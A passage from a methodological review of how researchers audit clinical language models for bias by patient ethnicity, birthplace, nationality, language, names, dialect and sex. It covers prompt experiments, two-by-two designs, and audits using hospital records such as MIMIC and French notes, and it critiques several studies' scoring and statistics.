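The problem is worse when the ethnic label itself names a place. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, tested seven US Census Bureau labels, which they call ethnicities. Four are "White", "Asian", "Middle Eastern or North African" and "Hispanic or Latino". The other three are for Black or African American patients, for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Every label except "White" refers to a place, and "Asian" and "Middle Eastern or North African" refer only to places.

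The researchers took 72 exam questions about patients in pain and cut each off after the sentence that mentioned the pain. They then added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed" and calculated how likely the model was to name each of nine opioids next. They compared the results for each label with those for a version that gave no ethnicity.

The same label had opposite effects in different models. "Middle Eastern or North African" made all nine opioids more likely in one model trained on medical text, and all nine less likely in one trained on web pages. But "White" also made seven of the nine less likely in the model trained on web pages, so much of the effect may have come from mentioning any ethnicity. A comparison with White patients, as in the pain audit, would have made that hard to see.

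The results are weak evidence about the models that hospitals use. The researchers trained these models themselves, and the largest had 179 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while commercial models typically have billions. The score also counts every drug that became significantly more or less likely equally, regardless of size, so a tiny but consistent change counts as much as a large one.

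The design still helps illustrate what the labels mean. For "Middle Eastern or North African", the researchers wrote one set of prompts for each half of the label and chose between them at random for each case, so the result mixes responses to the two halves. If a model offered more opioids to "North African" patients and fewer to "Middle Eastern" ones, the combined label might show no effect, much as a category for all of Africa can hide opposite gaps between countries.

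Even the model's response to "North African" alone would be ambiguous, because "a North African man" could describe someone who landed in France last week or someone whose grandparents did. To separate ethnicity from birthplace, the auditor has to state both and vary them independently. For example, four versions of a prompt could describe a woman of Algerian or French descent born in Lyon or Algiers, one for each combination. A difference in responses between the cities would show an effect of birthplace, and a difference between the descents would show an effect of ethnicity. Experiments that change only the country or nationality cover half of this design, because they don't vary descent.

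### Names and dialect

Models can also react to indirect cues, which are more common in real notes than ethnic labels. The most obvious cue is the patient's name. Researchers have long sent employers identical job applications under different names to test for discrimination, and Young and Matthews adapted this method to their six cases. They replaced the patient's race and sex with a name such as Lakisha Washington, Jose Hernandez or Emily Walsh, using two names for each group.

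Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but the gap depended on the White man's name. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men, when the model may have reacted to just one name. The differences are small, and the researchers did not test them formally, but they are a good reason to use several names.

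Names also suggest age, class and region, and often national origin. The "Asian" patients in this part of the audit had two Chinese names, Wei Zhang and Mei Chen, and two Japanese names, Hiroshi Tanaka and Yuki Tanaka. The model's reaction to these names would be weak evidence of how it treats patients with Indian or Pakistani names, who make up much of the Asian population in England. The researchers chose the Asian and Hispanic names themselves and did not check which group people associate with them.

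Changing a patient's name comes closer to testing perceived ethnicity than changing the birthplace does. Of the two invented patients from Lyon, the woman born there probably has a name that sounds North African to French people, while the man born in Algiers has a French name. But a name test can't distinguish her from a cousin with the same surname who recently arrived from Algiers, so it combines ethnicity with possible migration.

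Removing names from the notes may not prevent this. Chen and Xiao (2026), cited by Young and Matthews, found that the prose of résumés still contained clues to people's identity after the obvious details were removed.

Dialect is another such clue. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English or Standard American English. Although the prompts didn't mention race, the models made harsher decisions about speakers of African American English, such as matching them with less prestigious jobs. The experiment did not involve medical decisions, and Young and Matthews list dialect among the cues they have yet to test.

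African American English is associated with an ethnic group, but also with region and class, and many Black Americans do not use it. A model's response to the dialect is therefore not quite a response to the patient being Black. In health care, dialect matters more when patients type their own symptoms into a chatbot than in doctors' notes, which are usually in standard language and include dialect mainly when they quote a patient.

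Different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared cues across 14.8 million prompts. According to Young and Matthews, the cues caused changes that overlapped only partly, and the apparent bias varied in size and direction. A model that doesn't respond to the word "Black" may still respond to the name Jamal. An audit should therefore use the cues that appear in the text the model will receive.

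### Label tests outside the United States

Label tests can be run in countries that restrict ethnic data, because an invented patient has no personal data to protect. A French hospital could test how a model's output changes when a patient is described as "maghrébin" (North African) without asking the CNIL for access to anyone's ethnicity. For a hospital that records only where its patients were born, this may be the easiest way to learn anything about ethnic bias in a model.

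An audit outside the United States cannot simply rely on American results. Young and Matthews used racial categories from US health research and wrote their prompts only in English. Their finding that "Black" and "Hispanic" had little effect is not evidence of how "maghrébin" would affect results in a French note, or "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" in an English one. They have drafted translations of their cases but have not yet published results in other languages.

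Researchers have begun to test models with other countries' categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes tests of three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on patients' ethnicity, sex, income, education and insurance. When the models generated patients for medical teaching, Baichuan underrepresented ethnic minorities more often than the other two did. The main ethnic distinction in China is between the Han majority and the officially recognised minorities. All of these groups would probably count as Asian under the seven US labels, so an audit using those labels could not detect a difference between them.

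A French auditor would therefore need to choose labels and names that French staff actually use, put them in French notes, and remeasure the noise floor on those notes.

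## Experiments that change a patient's country, nationality or language

A patient in Tokyo may rightly get different advice from one in Chicago, even for an illness where an ethnic label should make no difference. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) notes that the presence of diseases such as malaria and Zika varies widely with geography. Health systems differ too, so a patient who should go straight to an emergency department in one country may do better to see a clinic doctor first in another. If a model's advice changes with the patient's location, the change is therefore not necessarily a bias.

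In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) call any change in a model's answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes without a clinical justification. Whether a change is clinically justified depends on which fact about place the experiment alters.

| Detail changed | When different advice may be right | A change that would be hard to justify |
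|---|---|---|
| Present location | Local diseases or available care differ | A less thorough examination in a poor district |
| Birthplace | The patient may have met a disease there | A longer wait for a patient with chest pain |
| Nationality | The question concerns insurance or the right to treatment | A different diagnosis |
| Language | The patient needs an interpreter or a translated leaflet | A different level of urgency |

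Of the three, nationality is the weakest medical reason for changing advice. A Moroccan citizen who has always lived in Lille has had the same exposure to tuberculosis as her French neighbours, apart from any through trips abroad or visitors from abroad. Her nationality may affect who pays for a scan, but not whether she needs one. When an experiment describes someone only as "a Nigerian patient", the phrase could refer to citizenship or to where the patient has lived, so part of any change in the advice may be justified and part may not.

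### The same symptoms in six languages

A patient's language can affect a model's advice even when the prompt mentions no country. Wong (2026) tested this in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and one invented patient. The patient is 38 and has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers do not relieve, with worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. Possible causes range from a tension headache to raised pressure inside the skull.

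Wong wrote the description separately in each of six languages instead of using machine translation, and ran each version 30 times. The model had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then repeated the experiment with an extra sentence, in the same language as the description, saying that the patient was in the United States.

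| Language | Average severity, no location given | Sent to the emergency room, no location given | Sent to the emergency room, US location given |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

When the prompt named no location, the model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language but never sent the Hindi or Japanese speaker to the emergency room. Naming the United States sharply raised the rate of emergency room referrals in every language except English. Naming Tokyo in the English prompt lowered the rate from 30% to 7%, and naming Mumbai lowered it to 0%.

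Wong also had the model translate the Japanese description into English and then assess the translation. The model recommended the emergency room in 37% of runs, close to the 30% for the original English. The Japanese description therefore contained the same clinical information, and its low rate was at least partly due to the language itself.

Wong proposes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs. On this view, the model would associate Japanese with Japan, where patients usually go to a clinic first, and English with the United States, where doctors are quicker to send people to hospital. The advice might then suit a Japanese speaker in Tokyo but not a Hindi-speaking immigrant in San Francisco. The model's written reasons never mentioned location, so a doctor reading them would not notice the problem.

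### Whether language stands in for location

The gap between 30% and 0% is too large to plausibly be chance, but the Chinese and Spanish results are too close to the others to rank.

The best evidence that location matters comes from the English prompts. The model chose the emergency room 12 times out of 30 for the United States, twice for Tokyo and never for Mumbai. All three prompts included a sentence about location, so the presence of such a sentence cannot explain the difference.

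The evidence that language works *through* location is weaker. If it did, giving every patient the same location should have brought the six languages' rates together, but the spread between the highest and lowest grew from 30 percentage points to 57. Japanese ended up close to English, at 47% against 40%, while the other four ranged from 70% to 97%. Arabic had the same rate as English before Wong added the location, and a rate 50 points higher afterwards.

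Something other than an assumed country must therefore contribute. A message in Chinese from someone in the United States might suggest a traveller or a newcomer without a regular doctor, for whom the emergency room is a more natural choice. Wong's general instructions to the model were always in English, which could strengthen that impression. Neither possibility has been tested. An obvious test would add "Tokyo" to the Japanese prompt and "Mumbai" to the Hindi one. If the rates stayed near zero, Wong's explanation would be more plausible, but if they rose, the model would be reacting partly to the mention of any location.

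As a remedy, Wong suggests telling the model where the patient is, which makes sense if the problem is a wrong guess about location. In this experiment, however, adding the location moved English speakers from among the most likely to be sent to the emergency room to the least likely.

Studies outside medicine also suggest that language has effects of its own. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a study of job recommendations, found that the language of the prompt significantly affected gender and country biases, but the host country did not. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the scores models gave in decision-making tasks often depended on the language of the question.

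A person's writing can also suggest ethnicity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), when questions were written in the styles of different groups, models were more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek medical attention. They were less likely to give this advice to users of mixed ethnicity. A model that responds differently to Hindi might therefore be reacting to an assumed ethnic group as well as, or instead of, an assumed country.

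Wong acknowledges that the experiment covered only one model and one set of symptoms, and that no clinicians assessed the case. Without their judgement, we can't tell whether 0% or 97% is closer to good care, in Tokyo or elsewhere. Wong also chose an ambiguous case because context can more easily change the decision in such cases. The effect would probably be smaller for a patient with an obvious emergency.

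### A note that mentions an interpreter

Most hospital notes are in the hospital's language even when the patient speaks another one. Aljohani and colleagues tested this with English notes about children in an American emergency department. They took 352 real cases, added one line at a time, such as the child's race or the need for an interpreter, and asked open-source models to assign one of five urgency levels. They also told the models in the prompt to ignore race and language.

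One small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, still reacted. It rated 17% of cases more urgent and 9% less urgent when a line was added about the family needing an interpreter. When the added line was about the family speaking English, it rated 5% more urgent and 14% less urgent. The direction matches Wong's results for patients in the United States, where speakers of other languages were sent to the emergency room more often. The similarity is only suggestive, since the models, patients and questions were different.

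This model gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so its noise floor was zero, yet the line about speaking English changed 19% of its answers. Adding any line seems to change some of the model's answers, and the noise floor does not measure that effect. It is therefore fairer to compare two notes with different added lines than to compare a note with an added line to one without.

After the researchers trained the same model further on triage cases, the two lines about language each changed only 5% to 6% of its answers. The model still responded to medical facts, rating every case as more urgent when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure. A model can therefore become less sensitive to language without ignoring all new information.

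### Tropical diseases in San Francisco

Changing a patient's location can make a different diagnosis more likely to be right. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) uses 52 descriptions of patients from places where their diseases occur. One describes a 28-year-old man in Uíge province, Angola, who has a fever, severe headaches and confusion, and sleeps during the day. The expected diagnosis is sleeping sickness.

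Google's Gemini Ultra gave the expected diagnosis 61.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell when the researchers changed every patient's location to San Francisco. It fell least when the description included both general and specific symptoms and risk factors, such as contact with animals.

This fall may reflect sound reasoning rather than bias. The researchers still counted the original disease as the right answer, but sleeping sickness is a much less likely explanation for a fever in San Francisco than in Angola, so a good doctor might also change the diagnosis. The result does suggest a danger for travellers and recent immigrants, whose present location is weak evidence of where they caught a disease. Asiedu and colleagues warn that a model might rely on location without considering such visits. An auditor could test this by writing that the man lives in San Francisco but arrived from Uíge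 two weeks ago, which should make the sleeping-sickness diagnosis more likely again.

In a separate test, the researchers described the patients as Asian, Black or White and found no significant difference in accuracy. They used only the original locations, which already suggested the disease. Race might matter more in San Francisco, if the model treated "Black" as a sign that the patient had come from Africa, but the researchers did not test that combination.

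A larger set of 2,635 questions varied ethnicity, origin and location. The researchers instructed a model to choose ethnic groups found in each location, which made the patients realistic but linked ethnicity to location. If a model answering the questions had done worse for some patients, the researchers could not have told whether ethnicity or location was responsible.

They also translated the 52 descriptions into French, and Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell to 46%. The translations named the same places, so an inferred location probably doesn't explain the drop. The model may have been worse at medicine in French, which is a more ordinary problem than the one Wong describes but no less serious for the patient.

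Comparing questions from different countries is less informative than changing only the country in the same patient's case. In *AfriMed-QA* (2024), GPT-4o scored about 9 percentage points lower on questions written by African medical experts than on US exam questions. Yet models did comparatively well on questions that mentioned African places. Trainees had written most of those questions, which may have made them easier. Because the content changed along with the place, neither result shows how the place name alone affects a model.

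### Ratings of places and guesses about nationality

Some well-known work on "geographic bias" does not involve patients. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. On factual subjects, such as temperature and population density, the ratings closely followed the real figures. On subjects such as residents' attractiveness, morality and intelligence, the models tended to give lower ratings to poorer places, including most of Africa.

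The researchers measured bias on these sensitive subjects by multiplying three quantities: how closely the ratings followed a measure of living conditions, how widely the ratings varied, and the square of the share of questions the model answered. A model that gave every place the same rating, or refused to rate any, would score zero.

This shows that models have absorbed ugly associations with places, but not that they give worse medical advice to people who live there. It also cannot distinguish between residents of the same place. The invented woman from Lyon and a neighbour whose parents came from Brittany would share coordinates and therefore a rating. Manvi and colleagues regard this breadth as an advantage because race, culture and religion all vary by location, but it is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know which of them affects the model.

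*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to medical use. It tests whether models are trustworthy in health care, using 28,800 questions in 15 languages. For the test of national origin, the researchers removed the nationality from medical sentences, asked 13 models to fill the gap, and measured how uneven the answers were. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the least uneven answers. Three models trained specifically for medicine gave the most uneven ones, especially in languages with little training text, such as Somali and Hausa.

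Like Zack and colleagues' test of invented patients, this shows what a model fills in when a patient's nationality isn't given, not how it treats a patient whose nationality is stated.

The score itself is also hard to interpret. It is a statistic called skewness:

skewness = average cubed deviation ÷ (average squared deviation)^(3/2)

Ghosh and colleagues do not say which numbers go into the formula, but the inputs are presumably the number of times the model names each nationality. Suppose a model fills 100 gaps from a list of five nationalities. If it writes "American" all 100 times, the skewness is 1.5. If it writes "American" 24 times and each of the others 19 times, the skewness is also 1.5, because the formula divides out the size of the differences. A high score shows that the model names a few nationalities more often than the rest, but not how much more often.

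Another part of CLINIC asks models to choose between two people, for instance to decide who gets the last ventilator. The descriptions differ in attributes such as race, nationality, income or education, and the best response is to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the group of languages, and the three medical models refused 22% to 37% of the time. This task is closer to a decision about care, but the published scores combine all the attributes, so they do not show whether nationality led to more unjustified choices than race did.

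### Separate scores for nationality and race

Other tests do separate nationality from race. BBQ, a widely used set of questions from 2021, describes two people and asks about them, often without giving enough information to answer. A biased model then picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of answering that it cannot tell. As Manvi and colleagues note, BBQ puts nationality and race in different categories, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

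*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), an audit outside medicine, scored six models' advice about immigrant students separately from their advice about students of different races. The models slightly favoured immigrants overall, but were less likely to identify them as gifted when the prompt contained little information. The racial differences varied with the context. A single score for "origin" would have hidden these patterns.

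Averages across a language can hide differences too. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of stereotypes in six models, found only a small overall difference between Spanish and German because the social categories ranked in opposite orders in the two languages. It also reported separate results for countries that share a language, which an audit by language alone would merge.

Even separate scores can measure a mixture, since a model may picture the immigrant as Latino and the Black student as American-born.

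### Changing place and ethnicity in one experiment

A two-by-two design separates place from ethnicity by using four prompts, one for each combination of birthplace and descent. For example, the prompts could describe a patient in Lyon with a persistent cough, and the auditor could count how often a model recommends a tuberculosis test.

| | Born in Lyon, always lived there | Born in Algiers, arrived last year |
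|---|---|---|
| French descent | 10% | 40% |
| Algerian descent | 25% | 70% |

Across the rows, the patient's geographic history adds 30 percentage points for patients of French descent and 45 for those of Algerian descent, an average of 37.5. Down the columns, descent adds 15 points for patients born in Lyon and 30 for recent arrivals, an average of 22.5.

An ordinary label test that replaced "French" with "Algerian" might move the model from the top left cell to the bottom right, a rise of 60 points. The auditor could not tell how much of that rise came from geographic history and how much from descent. The two-by-two design attributes 37.5 points to geographic history, which past exposure may justify, and 22.5 to descent, which is much harder to justify once the prompt states where the patient has lived. The woman from Lyon belongs in the bottom left cell. Her birthplace gives no reason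 for extra tests, yet the model recommends them 2.5 times as often for her as for a neighbour of French descent.

An auditor who changed only one detail at a time would miss the interaction between them, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the other. Starting from the top left, geographic history alone adds 30 points and descent alone adds 15, so the rate with both would be 55% if the effects simply added. The actual rate is 70%, and the extra 15 points are the interaction. Aljohani and colleagues could not have found an interaction between race and the need for an interpreter, because they never put both in the same note.

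An auditor would need roughly four times as many cases to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect. With 100 independent cases in each cell, chance could move either average effect by about 8 points up or down, and the interaction by about 17.

No published experiment on patients seems to cross birthplace or nationality with ethnicity in this way. The nearest example concerns applicants for jobs, loans and grants. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) first found that four models gave higher scores to candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) than to equally qualified candidates from three Latin American universities. MIT was both the most prestigious university and the only one in the United States, so either its prestige or its location could explain the higher scores.

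They then added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one to complete a two-by-two design. The average scores out of 10 were as follows.

| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious university | 7.76 | 7.53 |
| Less prestigious university | 7.47 | 7.45 |

Prestige raised the score by 0.19 points on average, and an American location raised it by 0.13. Both effects are small but larger than chance would easily explain. The location effect came mostly from the prestigious universities, where the American university had an advantage of 0.23 points, compared with only 0.02 among the others.

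The first experiment also crossed the universities with an English, a Spanish (Juan Carlos Rodriguez) and an Arabic name, and found no significant difference between the names. This is the closest it came to crossing ethnicity with place, but it used only one name per group, and neither a name nor a university's location shows where an applicant was born.

An audit that varies patient attributes should probably include language as a third attribute, because it can change how much ethnicity affects a model's answers. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on the same scenarios in English and Mandarin. The effect of race was about half as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of gender was about twice as large. Adding a second language to the tuberculosis example would double the number of prompts from four to eight. An audit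 for a hospital whose notes are all in French could leave out the second language, but an audit of a chatbot that patients write to in French and Arabic would need all eight prompts.

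## Audits built on real patient records

An audit of real records, unlike a prompt experiment, can measure how often a model is wrong about real patients, but only for groups that the hospital recorded. Hospitals choose what to record for their own purposes, and those choices largely determine which claims an audit can support.

### Guessing gender from French notes

*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models predict a patient's gender from social details. The data came from 1,700 anonymised extracts from notes at Nantes University Hospital, each covering a patient's family, work and habits. Annotators had already marked details such as marital status, job, smoking and origin. The researchers kept the 958 notes that gave an occupation and at least three details. Of these patients, 52%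 were men.

French grammar would have revealed whether a patient was male or female, since a male nurse is an *infirmier* and a female nurse an *infirmière*. The researchers therefore turned each note into a list of gender-neutral entries, with every job in both forms. Nine models then rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

The models often guessed, and their guesses followed stereotypes about work. Most models linked manual workers with men and clerical, shop and service staff with women. Nine students who rated 100 of the notes showed similar associations, although four gave mostly near-neutral ratings.

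The researchers scored each model by how far its ratings typically were from 4, with a plus sign if they leaned male overall. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.25 out of a possible 3. The score doesn't show how one-sided the guesses were, since a model that rated 51 patients 7 and 49 patients 1 would score the same as one that rated everyone 7. The study also measures stereotyping rather than error, because the score ignores the patients' real gender and counts a confident guess that a builder is a man as bias even when it is right.

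### One field with three names

Ngo and colleagues call one of the social details "ethnicity/country of birth" in their main text. Their appendix calls it "Origin" and defines it as the patient's country of birth, which is a geographic fact. The models saw it under the French heading *Origine*, without the definition, so a model that reads "Origine: Maroc" could take it to mean that the patient's family is Moroccan.

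The paper discusses findings about gender but none about origin. If the models had guessed "male" more often when the field named Eritrea, the researchers could have claimed that the models associate an Eritrean origin with men. That result would not have supported a claim about an ethnic group, since Eritrea has several, or about the care that a model would recommend for Eritrean patients. The guesses might even have been accurate, if most of the hospital's Eritrean patients were men.

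The field comes from Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025), who built the collection of notes and described it in *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*. In their table of definitions, they label the field "Ethnicity" but define it as the patient's country of birth. They explain in a footnote that European law restricts the use of ethnic data, so country of birth often replaces it. The preprint, *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025), gave the same definition but labelled the row "Ethnicity/Country of birth" and had no footnote.

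The examples in the table are less clear than the definition. One is "Originaire du Maroc" ("from Morocco"), which a doctor might also write about someone whose parents came from there. If the invented woman from Lyon told a doctor about her family, the doctor could write "originaire d'Algérie", and an annotator would record Algeria as her country of birth.

### What doctors write down and what the hospital knows

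A doctor, a language-technology researcher and an epidemiologist annotated the 1,700 extracts by hand, and Ngo and colleagues used those annotations. The annotations contain only 103 mentions of origin. Bazoge and colleagues also trained a model to extract the details. In the test extracts, it found 15 of the 21 mentions of origin, with one false positive. In complete notes about patients with tuberculosis or a motor neurone disease, it found 6 of 27, and 8 of the 14 origins it reported were wrong. A newer model would probably do better, but it could not extract an origin that the doctor had not recorded.

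Yet the hospital does record where its patients were born. Bazoge and colleagues compare 1,397 patients born in France with 239 born abroad, which accounts for all but 10 of the 1,646 patients. They don't name the source of these birthplaces, but it must be another part of the hospital's records, because the extracts contain only 103 mentions of origin. Even if each mention were about a different patient born abroad, the extracts would not give the origins of at least 136 of the 239.

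The mentions are not a random sample either. According to Bazoge and colleagues, notes are more likely to record origin for patients who are not "Caucasian", and French doctors usually record ethnic data only when they think it matters for care. A group built from these mentions would contain patients whose origin a doctor had noticed, so it would reflect perceived ethnicity more than birthplace.

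The extracts contained an average of 5.45 social details for patients born in France and 4.87 for those born abroad. This difference matters for any audit because it is a small, real example of the problem in World C of the invented hospital, where staff wrote less about some patients than about others.

### Changing a patient's sex in real notes

Researchers in Bordeaux used real patient notes to study how nurses assign levels of urgency to emergency patients. They trained a language model on past visits until it imitated the nurses' decisions. A second model then rewrote each remaining note so that a man became a woman or the reverse, without changing the medical facts, and the first model assigned a level to both versions. If nurses take women's symptoms less seriously, the first model should tend to rate the female versions as less urgent.

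Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, applied this approach to 144,888 visits, half for training and half for testing. They left out patients with conditions specific to one sex, such as pregnancy or prostate disease. Two reviewers checked 500 of the rewritten notes and found no serious failures.

Changing a man's note to describe a woman made the predicted level less urgent more often than more urgent, by 1.3 percentage points. Changing a woman's note to describe a man had the opposite effect, by 0.8 points. Guerra-Adames and colleagues add these figures and conclude that women are 2.1 points more likely to get a less urgent level, which they equate to more than 200,000 such decisions a year in France. But both figures compare female and male versions of the same notes, for two separate sets of patients, so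 they should be averaged. That gives about 1.1 points and some 110,000 decisions a year. The average level differed by 0.011, which also fits the lower figure.

Averaging also cancels any change caused by the rewriting itself, which can be large. When the researchers removed the field for sex and altered only the wording, the predictions shifted by 10 to 12 points in the same direction, whether men were rewritten as women or women as men. Because the shift was the same both ways, it is more likely a reaction to rewritten text than an effect of sex, although the researchers suggest that wording and recorded sex have opposite effects.

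Even the corrected result is evidence about a model that imitates the nurses imperfectly. The model's agreement with the nurses was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A smaller model trained only on the hospital's notes showed a similar skew on one measure and a weaker one on another, so the effect probably doesn't come only from the general text used to train large models. In related work, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025) reports that the bias was stronger with female nurses and weaker with experienced ones.

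### Why origin is harder to change than sex

The Bordeaux team could not have started with origin. Their project plan, *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs* (Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), describes the patient's sex and age and the nurse's sex as "the only permissible demographic information".

Their interviews suggest that origin would have been worth studying. Some of the ten triage nurses interviewed about their work in Bordeaux and Paris mentioned "Mediterranean syndrome", a stereotype that patients from around the Mediterranean exaggerate their pain. Some nurses also paid closer attention to groups who they believed came to hospital only when seriously ill. Stereotypes could therefore make a patient's triage level more or less urgent, depending on the group.

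Guerra-Adames and colleagues say that their method can test other protected attributes if researchers have the inputs to the decision and a well-specified way to change the attribute. Both conditions are harder to meet for origin than for sex. Every patient has a recorded sex, which the auditor can switch to the other value. Most notes don't mention origin, so the auditor would have to insert it, which amounts to a prompt experiment using real notes. The auditor would also have to choose what replaces "from Algeria", and whether to change the patient's job, travel history or need for an interpreter too. The team excluded pregnant patients, and an auditor of origin would similarly have to exclude cases where origin is medically relevant, such as possible malaria.

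If staff describe two groups differently in clinical notes, swapping one word also leaves most of that difference in place. *Write It Like You See It* (2022), an American study of Black and White patients, reports detectable differences in notes by race, which lead models to make different recommendations.

A harder problem is that nurses see the patient, while the model has only the notes. Suppose nurses assign less urgent levels to patients who look North African but never record anything about appearance. The model is trained on those biased levels, but nothing in the notes correlates with the bias, so the model cannot learn to connect it with North African patients. Inserting "North African" into the notes would then measure only associations the model had learned from other data. Neither a zero result nor a large effect would show whether the nurses were biased. To test them this way,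 a hospital would need to record perceived ethnicity at triage and include it in the model's training data.

### The race field in a Boston database

Many American audits use MIMIC, a collection of anonymised records from one Boston hospital. Unlike the Bordeaux data, MIMIC records race. The Bordeaux team repeated its experiment on MIMIC, but again changed only the patient's sex. The female versions of the records were rated less urgent by about 2.2 points on average.

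*See Me, Believe Me* (2024) explains that the race field in MIMIC-III, an older release, is called "ethnicity" and often combines race with a region of origin, as in "Asian – Vietnamese". Such an entry suggests national origin but not birthplace, since the patient could have been born in Boston. The study kept only the race from these entries. It also dropped patients whose entry was "other", "multi-race", "unknown" or a refusal to answer, because it could not match them to a race.

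Merging groups gives researchers the larger samples they often need. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports 3,012 White patients in MIMIC's collection of heart ultrasounds, but only 115 Asian patients and four American Indians. According to *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025), earlier American studies of unequal care mostly compared White, Black and Hispanic patients because other groups were too small.

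But merging groups also limits what a finding can mean. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimated how high a MIMIC patient's risk of death had to be before staff sent the patient to intensive care. The threshold was 6.4% for Asian patients, 4.7% for White patients and below 4% for Black and Hispanic patients. If the higher threshold for Asian patients reflects worse access to intensive care, the hospital cannot tell from the merged label whether the problem affects Vietnamese patients, Indian patients or everyone in the category, or whether language plays a part. The study left out Native Americans because there were too few, and "Other" because the category was not specific enough.

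Leaving out "Other" was sensible. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), the "Other" group from MIMIC-III had 4,129 intensive-care patients, of whom 16.3% died in hospital. More than half of them (2,186) were of unknown race, and 20.3% of these died. Another 573 had an entry that fitted no category, and 14% of them died. By subtraction, the death rate among the remaining 1,370 was about 11%.

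The high rate for "Other" therefore comes mostly from missing data. Perhaps staff could not ask the sickest patients about their race. If a model made more errors about this group, an auditor might mistake its poorer performance on very ill patients for a racial gap.

### Comparing a model with the notes it learned from

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tried to find out whether the model's associations between groups and words were copied from its training text or arose in some other way. ClinicalBERT is a small model trained on MIMIC-III notes to predict missing words, so its predictions can be compared with the notes.

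Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". Soetan always used a White man as the reference, then counted how often each word occurred in notes about patients from each racial group.

Of 32 significant differences in the model, 21 were in the opposite direction to those in the notes, including 12 of 15 for Black patients. For example, "requested" was almost twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises in the model, so balancing the training data would probably not be enough.

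The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The paper's tables list 17 significant differences, not 32. The word counts also appear to be very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, which is the rate that one occurrence in a sample of 2,100 words would give. "Agitated" never occurs in the sample for Asian patients, but a single occurrence would have raised its rate above the rate for White patients.

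Sixteen of the listed differences concern Black, Hispanic or Asian patients, and 13 of these contradict the word counts. Seven of the contradictions depend on a difference of less than one word. The other six, which involve "refused", "requested" and "declined", have somewhat better support. Soetan also concedes that the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes, so the model may have reacted partly to unusual sentences.

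Comparing a model with its training notes is still useful, and a prompt experiment alone cannot do it. But the comparison would only support a conclusion about racial labels and word choice. It would not show that ClinicalBERT makes more mistakes about Black patients. It also would not show anything about Vietnamese patients, because the four racial groups do not separate them from other Asian patients.

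### Neighbourhoods as a third kind of geography

"Geographic" can also refer to the conditions where a patient lives. *EchoQA* (Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2025) turned MIMIC's heart-ultrasound reports into 771,244 questions with known answers, such as whether a valve leaks and how badly. It then checked whether models answered less accurately for patients from some neighbourhoods.

They divided neighbourhoods into four groups by the share of residents who were unemployed, had a disability, smoked, drank heavily, received public assistance or reported poor mental health. For each of these conditions, they calculated

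bias = average, over the four groups, of |score for the group − score for everyone|

The score measures how closely a model's answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. The best model, a version of Mistral-7B trained on these questions, scored 0.979 overall, and its bias was between 0.003 and 0.006. The bias figures printed for GPT-4o, Claude and Cohere's model are almost identical to their overall scores, so they are presumably a calculation error and do not measure bias.

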